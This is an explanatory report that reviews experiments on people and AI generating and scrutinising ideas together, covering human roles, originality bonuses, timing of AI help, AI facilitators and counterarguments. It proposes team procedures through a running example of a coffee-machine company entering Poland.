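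### Where in the process a person adds most

A company that plans to have AI do most of the work has to decide where to involve people. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories pass through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People did every step for some stories, and GPT-4 Turbo did every step for others. For the rest, people took one role and the model did everything else.

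| What people did | People per story | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.19 |
| Reviewed | 2 | 0.21 |
| Wrote the draft | 1 | 0.28 |
| Planned | 1 | 0.36 |
| Revised | 2 | 0.40 |
| Everything | 6 | 0.53 |

A single person added the most variety by planning the story. Stories that began with a human plan were nearly twice as varied as those written entirely by AI, and they lost only a little of that variety when the model revised them. Stories that a person drafted from an AI plan started out about as varied but lost more during revision.

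Human revision added slightly more variety than planning but required two people. Its stories also had the lowest average creativity rating of the four roles, at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for stories written entirely by AI. With about 24 chains in each arrangement, that difference could be due to chance.

Human reviewers had almost no effect on variety because the model's revisions of the stories mostly did not follow their advice. Reviewers may still find faults, which a diversity score does not measure. But a company that wants varied plans should ask people for the outline, not just for comments on what AI has written. The coffee-machine manager could write ten lines on how to enter Poland and then have the model expand them into twelve pages.

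### Rewarding originality

Jo and Raghavan tested whether a reward could persuade people to move away from the AI's text. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half the participants in each experiment could use AI. Some could earn a bonus for being among the most original, and others for meeting a standard of technical quality.

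Among people who wrote with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven measures of meaning and style. The smaller story experiment found a similar effect, but it could be due to chance. In both experiments, people who wrote with AI still produced less variety than people who wrote alone.

Rewarding originality seems to have worked mainly by reducing how much AI text people kept. In the pitch experiment, the researchers traced 87 percent of a typical participant's three-word sequences to the model when participants were rewarded for quality, and 67 percent when they were rewarded for originality. Better prompting does not appear to explain the gain. Story writers rewarded for originality spent up to 50 percent longer on their prompts, without a matching increase in variety. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so training staff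 to use these tools may not help.

Originality came with a modest loss of technical quality, as graded by an AI model. Lower quality does not fully explain the added variety, because pitches with the same quality score also varied more.

The two rewards also differed in that only the originality bonus was a contest with few winners. A contest inside a team might lead people to keep their best ideas to themselves. A manager could instead give credit for any idea that nobody else proposed, although these experiments did not test that.

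### Mixing people and AI in one search

People and AI can also build on each other's ideas over many rounds. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged contributors in five-by-five grids made up of people, GPT-4o agents, or a mix of the two. Starting from the same initial story, contributors spent 25 rounds choosing a story from a neighboring position and elaborating on it.

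The AI grid began with the most varied stories, but they became more alike as the agents settled on themes such as space. The grid that mixed people and AI agents began with about as little variety as the human grid and ended with the most. Shiiku and colleagues suggest that people kept elements of the original story, such as John and the key, while the AI agents added new material.

The mixed grid was still slightly less varied than the AI grid over the whole experiment. Its stories were also rated less creative, averaging 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the AI grid and 2.5 for the human grid. There were only enough contributions for one grid of each kind, so a repeat could turn out differently.

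*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested groups on a task with a right answer. Each group had 100 guesses to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and received a score for how close each guess was in meaning. After every ten guesses, a new turn began with the best guess from the previous turn as a hint. Mixed groups of people and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 87.8 points for the best guess in each turn, compared with 65.3 for groups of AI agents. The mixed groups also beat all-human groups, although the human groups had caught up by the last two turns.

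AI agents working without people nearly always stayed close to the hint, even when it was poor. People were more likely to try something unrelated when the hint had a low score, which gave the AI agents in mixed groups better places to search. Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the average to 72.8, but this gain was only about a third as large as the gain from adding people.

The players learned after each guess whether they were getting closer. A company planning to enter Poland gets no such feedback until it has spent money there, so a mixed group may have more trouble telling which ideas to build on.

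Variety may matter more over longer periods, when people can learn from the best of what others try. In a simulation in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), a population that used AI as a substitute had higher average skill at first, but a population that used AI as a complement overtook it after 18 generations because its members' skills varied more. The result depends on the modelers' assumptions about how much AI reduces variety and improves accuracy.

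### A procedure for a six-person team

Suppose the coffee-machine manager wants ideas for entering Poland from the salesperson, the finance colleague, the engineer, the head of repairs and a junior analyst. The procedure below takes each of the six people, including the manager, about 45 minutes, or four and a half person-hours in total. In the last column, "tested" means that an experiment on some task supports the step, even if nobody has tried it in a team like this one.

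| Step | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief (5 minutes) | The manager sends everyone half a page of facts, without a preferred option | Inferred from people's tendency to stay close to early suggestions |
| 2. Think alone (10 minutes) | Everyone writes three ideas without AI, in any language they like | Solo work tested; choice of language tentative |
| 3. Consult AI (10 minutes) | Everyone gives a model a problem from their own work and a randomly assigned persona or constraint, then asks for 20 ideas | Each kind of starting point tested on AI product ideas; combining them inferred |
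| 4. Write up (10 minutes) | Everyone submits their own three ideas and two from the model, stating the main point of each in their own words | Keeping one's own ideas tested with metaphors; the split between human and AI ideas inferred |
| 5. Pool and extend (10 minutes) | The analyst merges duplicates, and everyone adds one idea unlike any on the list | Pooling separate work tested; the extra idea inferred |

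In step 3, the head of repairs might start from the full spare-parts warehouse and ask for 20 ways to launch without holding extra stock. The engineer might be assigned the persona of a café owner in a small Polish town. If the company pays for models from three developers, two people could use each model. Terwiesch and colleagues tested pooling ideas from different models, but only with models working without people.

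The team ends up with 18 ideas that people had before consulting AI, 12 from AI and six that people added after reading the list, minus any duplicates. Each person has read 20 AI ideas instead of all 120. The manager can also give credit for ideas that only one person proposed, a milder version of the reward in Jo and Raghavan's experiments.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but a team can check part of it by counting duplicates in step 5. If four of the 12 AI ideas are the same distributor plan, the starting points were probably too similar, and the team should change them before the next session.

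## Ways of using AI that restore scrutiny

A team with a varied list of ideas still has to compare them and look for faults. Suppose the coffee-machine team meets on Tuesday, compares six ways to enter the Polish market and chooses a distributor. On Wednesday evening the manager asks a chatbot to polish the plan. It suggests letting cafés trade in their old machines, and the manager adds a page about it. The finance colleague and the head of repairs approved the plan on Tuesday, so neither reads the new page before the manager submits the budget.

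The team did scrutinize its plan, but the trade-in idea came too late. In experiments, AI helped teams most when they received its ideas before choosing what to keep. An AI facilitator helped groups choose correctly in one experiment but not in another. AI counterarguments made junior members more satisfied, though senior members still usually got their way.

### Ideas that arrive after the choice

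In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if a team gets AI ideas before or after the screen, the point at which it compares its options and keeps a few. They asked 148 teams of three students in China to invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. The teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes checking the result.

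Team members discussed the task in a shared chat. In some teams, each member could also consult an AI assistant in a private panel, either throughout the task, only while collecting ideas, or only while choosing and developing them. Other teams had no assistant. Four experts then rated the creativity of every proposal, mostly on 7-point scales.

| When the team had AI | Ideas at the screen | Proposals submitted | Average creativity rating |
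|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.39 |
| Only before the screen | 19.8 | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| Only after the screen | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.87 |

Teams with early access to the AI assistant scored 0.36 points (0.62 standard deviations) higher than teams with late access, although both had the same assistant for 15 minutes and used it about equally often. Teams with late access scored slightly higher than teams with no AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

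Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which AI ideas are, on average, as good as the team's own. Early access helps because a team with more ideas to choose from can keep better ones. If quality follows a bell curve and the team judges it perfectly, the best two of 4 ideas average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 20 average 1.64.

An idea that arrives after the screen doesn't have to compete in this way. Comparing it with the ideas already chosen takes time, and as the deadline approaches, the team would rather spend that time developing its proposals. If the team also expects some credit for submitting more proposals, it keeps the new idea without checking it. An unchecked idea's expected quality is the mean, which is 0 here, so adding it to two ideas that average 0.66 lowers the expected average to 0.44. With another proposal to develop, the team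 also has less time for each one.

The model also predicts that teams with a weak set of ideas will keep looking for more, because they have more to gain from another unchecked idea than teams with a strong set. In the experiment, teams that first received AI after the screen used 29 percent of their requests at that stage to ask for new options, compared with 11 percent for teams that had used it from the start. Both groups had the same assistant with the same instructions.

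The model's account of the screen is plausible but not proven. The experiment doesn't show that teams with 20 ideas recognized the best ones, which groups in Girotra and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to do. The assistant also had instructions to generate ideas before the screen and refine them afterward, which may explain some of the gap between early and late access. Teams with late access still received ratings no lower than those of teams without AI, possibly because the assistant's help in developing ideas made up for the unchecked ones.

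### Text that nobody else has read

Only the person who asked could see the assistant's answer, so teammates could discuss it only in their chat. Huang and colleagues split the assistant's answers into about 8,600 short passages and traced each one. With early access, 3.9 percent of the passages entered the final submission without appearing in the chat, compared with 9.6 percent with late access. The difference shrank but remained when the researchers compared similar kinds of request.

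This resembles the trade-in page in the coffee-machine plan, on a smaller scale. The unshared text did not seem to lower a team's creativity rating, but the experts weren't checking for a cost that only one team member would have recognized. An unread page could do more damage in a real budget than in a student's description of a smart refrigerator.

After every answer, some teams with early access saw a message warning that the answer might be inaccurate and encouraging them to discuss it with teammates. The share of submitted sentences that closely matched the assistant's text fell from 65 to 47 percent, but ratings did not clearly change.

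A company that uses AI both to write and to judge proposals may also miss the harm from late access. When ten language models scored the same proposals, they rated teams with AI above teams without it, as the experts had, but their scores did not differ between early and late access. The experts often disagreed with each other, so their ratings are an imperfect standard too.

The evidence is moderately strong. The researchers assigned teams at random and registered their plan in advance, but each schedule had only about 30 teams, and the difference between early and late access is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for multiple comparisons. The participants were also students working on a 40-minute task.

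A drawback of early access was that teams wrote down fewer of their own ideas, 1.3 on average compared with 3.9 without AI. This supports the order in the earlier procedure for collecting ideas, in which people think alone, then consult a model, then compare the results. If the model later suggests a new option, the simplest response is to compare it with the options the team has already kept. Huang and colleagues recommend this but have not tested it.

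### An AI facilitator in the discussion

A team can also bring the AI model into its discussion. Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups work on a hidden profile about hiring and gave some of them a facilitator that ran on GPT-5. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't supply the answer.

The facilitator read the group's chat and could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate by raising an alternative. After a new message, the system scored each intervention from 0 to 100 for how much it would help, and sent the highest-scoring one if its score was above 70. For example, a devil's-advocate message scored highly when members agreed quickly without raising objections.

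In one version, each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. In the other, a single facilitator wrote to the whole group. In each version, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6 percent) without a facilitator. With the two versions combined, the gain was 24 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 7 to 41 points.

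The two versions may have worked in different ways. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators did not clearly mention more of these facts, but they repeated widely known facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much each group discussed.

Part of the gain may have come from greater agreement rather than better judgment. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some groups, the facilitator might have helped persuade a third member to agree with two who would have been right anyway. The experiment also tested the three interventions together, so it can't show whether the devil's-advocate messages helped.

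The host-city experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, with 281 groups, was less encouraging. Their AI facilitator ran on the older GPT-4o, wrote to the group every 90 seconds, drew out quiet members and kept a list of pros and cons. Every member contributed a new fact in 61 percent of the groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39 percent of unaided groups. Yet only 23 percent of the AI-facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. A human facilitator didn't clearly help either, as 30 percent of the groups with one chose correctly.

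The results probably conflict partly because Alsobay and colleagues' task was harder. Each member's facts favored the same wrong city, so a group could agree on it immediately. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had a disagreement to resolve. The newer facilitator could also time its interventions and argue against an early consensus. No experiment has tested these explanations separately. If everyone on the coffee-machine team arrives in favor of a distributor, the manager shouldn't count on a facilitator to correct them.

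### Private help inside a discussion

The private facilitators messaged members individually, but they were assisting a group discussion. They worked from what all three people had written, and members could act on their messages by asking a question or sharing a fact with the group. Every fact about the candidates still came from a person. The facilitators' success therefore doesn't support the manager's evening alone with a chatbot.

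Suppose a private assistant reminds the manager during the meeting that the head of repairs hasn't spoken. The manager asks the head of repairs about the January launch and learns that the spare-parts warehouse is full until spring. The assistant had no information about the warehouse. The same suggestion would have been good advice if the manager had been using the assistant alone at home, but nobody would have been there to answer the question.

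Participants preferred the shared facilitator, rating it higher on seven of eight questions. The largest difference was on whether it felt like a collaborator. Some participants with private facilitators disliked that each member was getting different messages. Since the two versions were equally accurate, a team has little reason to choose the private one for a task like this.

### AI counterarguments and junior colleagues

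An AI devil's advocate has a clear advantage over a human one because the boss can't punish it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often struggle to argue convincingly for a view they don't hold. It describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' decisions about risk under some conditions. An AI model can produce a competent argument for almost any position, but its objections are not sincere dissent.

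They could also make it easier for a person with real doubts to speak. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one, for example when choosing a new team leader.

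Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI model read the chat and gently questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half, the model did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know that any of its messages came from the junior.

The table gives the juniors' average ratings on 7-point scales.

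| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

AI counterarguments made juniors feel more satisfied and less marginalized, but not safer disagreeing. One junior said that the AI model's dissent meant they were no longer the only person who stood out. Having the AI model relay the junior's own objections had the opposite effect. Some juniors had expected their views to carry more weight coming from the AI model, but then watched the seniors dismiss those views. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

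Relaying also created problems of authorship. Juniors complained that the model made their ideas sound too formal, and participants wondered who would be responsible if an AI message changed the decision. At work, relaying would make the finance colleague's sincere objection look like another argument the AI had produced on request.

Neither version seems to have given juniors much power. Final decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80 percent of the time. With counterarguments alone, juniors didn't write more than they did without AI. Those who could send private objections wrote somewhat longer messages, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

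The evidence is thin. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and because the decisions had no right answer, the experiment can't show whether counterarguments improved them. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposes that moderate challenge improves a group's decisions, while constant challenge overloads people and makes them want to stop using the tool. That is a hypothesis, but a team can reasonably ask for two or three strong counterarguments at a set point in the meeting and then turn the assistant off.

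### When AI takes over the conversation

An AI model that joins a group as a full member could make people listen to each other less. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a study that Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, posted in July 2026. Students had 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers to a stranded climber. Seventeen teams had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI teammate called Clever Lamarr.

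In all 16 teams, the AI teammate was the most talkative member, yet its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students in those teams also responded less to one another, averaging 0.065 on a measure of how much people's messages pick up on what others have said, compared with 0.098 in all-human teams. They felt that the team shared influence less equally, and they may have felt that they belonged less.

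This matters because an objection is useful only if someone responds to it. If the engineer doubts the repair costs and the next message is an upbeat AI summary of the distributor plan, the finance colleague may never address the doubt.

However, the AI teams had only two people, while the others had three, so group size may account for some of the difference. In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, Graffius (2026) points out that the AI teammate ran on a small model with a fixed personality, and that the study had no strong measure of decision quality. The students who felt least valued were in teams where the AI teammate talked most, but the researchers didn't deliberately vary how much it talked, so its talking may not have been the cause. The study is better evidence against this talkative teammate than against using AI in meetings generally.

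The facilitator experiments support that reading. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups sent about as many messages with a facilitator as without one and rated their discussions about the same. Alsobay and colleagues also found no clear change in how many messages people sent or how they felt about their group. Those facilitators had a narrow job, whereas Clever Lamarr was meant to be a teammate. The tasks and models also differed, but a narrow role seems safer.

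### Making AI use visible

Colleagues can't review AI conversations they never see. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), an account of one team's project, suggests that people under deadline pressure may turn to private AI sessions and lose track of what their teammates are doing. It offers this as a hypothesis to test.

One remedy is to use AI in a shared workspace. Claude Tag works in channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and Anthropic's Cat Wu told Fortune (2026) that everyone in the channel can see the work and "steer it in the right direction". If the coffee-machine manager had asked for help there, the head of repairs could have noticed the January launch date and objected before the plan was finished. Chow and colleagues' vignettes suggest that people remain more willing to consult a colleague when the colleague can see the exchange.

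People who can see an exchange may not read it, though. The head of repairs may belong to 30 channels and have no reason to open the one about Poland. A manager who wants scrutiny has to ask a particular person to look at a particular part of the plan.

Visibility can also discourage people from using good advice. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images into categories. They answered, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. An evaluator's ratings would help decide which workers were offered more work at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for some of them, also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI recommendation.

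Workers switched to the AI recommendation in 30.5 percent of cases when the evaluator could not see them switch and 26.2 percent when the evaluator could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 percent in private to 76.4 percent when the evaluator could see. They had little reason to hide good use of the tool, because they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their strong work records did not help.

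The workers mainly feared that relying on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. They may have been right to worry. When Almog later had some of them rate other workers, the raters penalized three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended only on the accuracy of the workers they rated.

This experiment differs from a shared workspace in important ways. The evaluator was a stranger who had influence over future work and saw only a tally, while a colleague in a shared channel can see the question, the answer and what the person did with it. The AI tool recommended image categories rather than discussing plans. Still, a manager whose boss reads the channel might ask fewer questions there or move them to a private chatbot, leaving colleagues even less to review.

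A company can reduce this risk by asking people to share only what a reviewer needs, such as the facts they gave the model, the options they rejected and any figures it supplied. They can leave out how many questions they asked and how many sentences the model wrote, which is the kind of tally that put Almog's workers off. Nobody has tested whether this limited disclosure avoids the problem.

### A review procedure for one plan

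All this is too much effort for a routine email, but it may be worthwhile for a plan that is expensive to reverse. The procedure below starts once the coffee-machine team has a list of possible routes into Poland, including any that AI suggested. It involves the manager, the salesperson, the finance colleague, the engineer and the head of repairs.

| Step | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
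| 1. Share the inputs (30 minutes, manager) | The manager sends the options, the facts given to the model and the figures it supplied, but no recommendation | Using AI before the screen tested; this form of disclosure untested |
| 2. Write separately (10 minutes, each colleague) | Each colleague writes down one missing fact and the most serious problem they see | Inferred from research on hidden profiles and rank |
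| 3. Pool the facts (20 minutes, everyone) | Everyone shares facts before preferences, while an AI facilitator summarizes and prompts quiet members | Sharing facts first tested; AI facilitators tested, with mixed results |
| 4. Hear the other side (10 minutes, everyone) | The assistant posts up to three counterarguments, and people say which ones they believe | Counterarguments tested, with more satisfied juniors but no known effect on accuracy; the second part inferred |
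| 5. Choose (15 minutes, everyone) | The manager speaks last, and the team records its choice and its reasons | Inferred from research on rank |
| 6. Develop the plan (manager) | The manager uses AI to develop the chosen option, and sends any new option back to the team | Using AI before and after the screen tested; the return to the team untested |
| 7. Check the changes (15 minutes, finance colleague) | The finance colleague reads everything added since the meeting and can send the plan back | Untested |

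Apart from the writing in step 6, this takes a little over five person-hours, about as much as the hour-long meeting the manager skipped. If the team has no suitable tool to act as the facilitator in step 3, a person can keep a list of facts and ask who hasn't spoken. Under step 7, the manager can't submit the budget until the finance colleague has read the additions.

In step 2, the head of repairs writes that the spare-parts warehouse is full until spring. The team learns this before anyone has defended a launch date, and moves the launch from January to May. In step 6, the chatbot suggests the trade-in scheme, and the manager now has to send it to the others before adding it. The head of repairs asks where the company would store several hundred old coffee machines.
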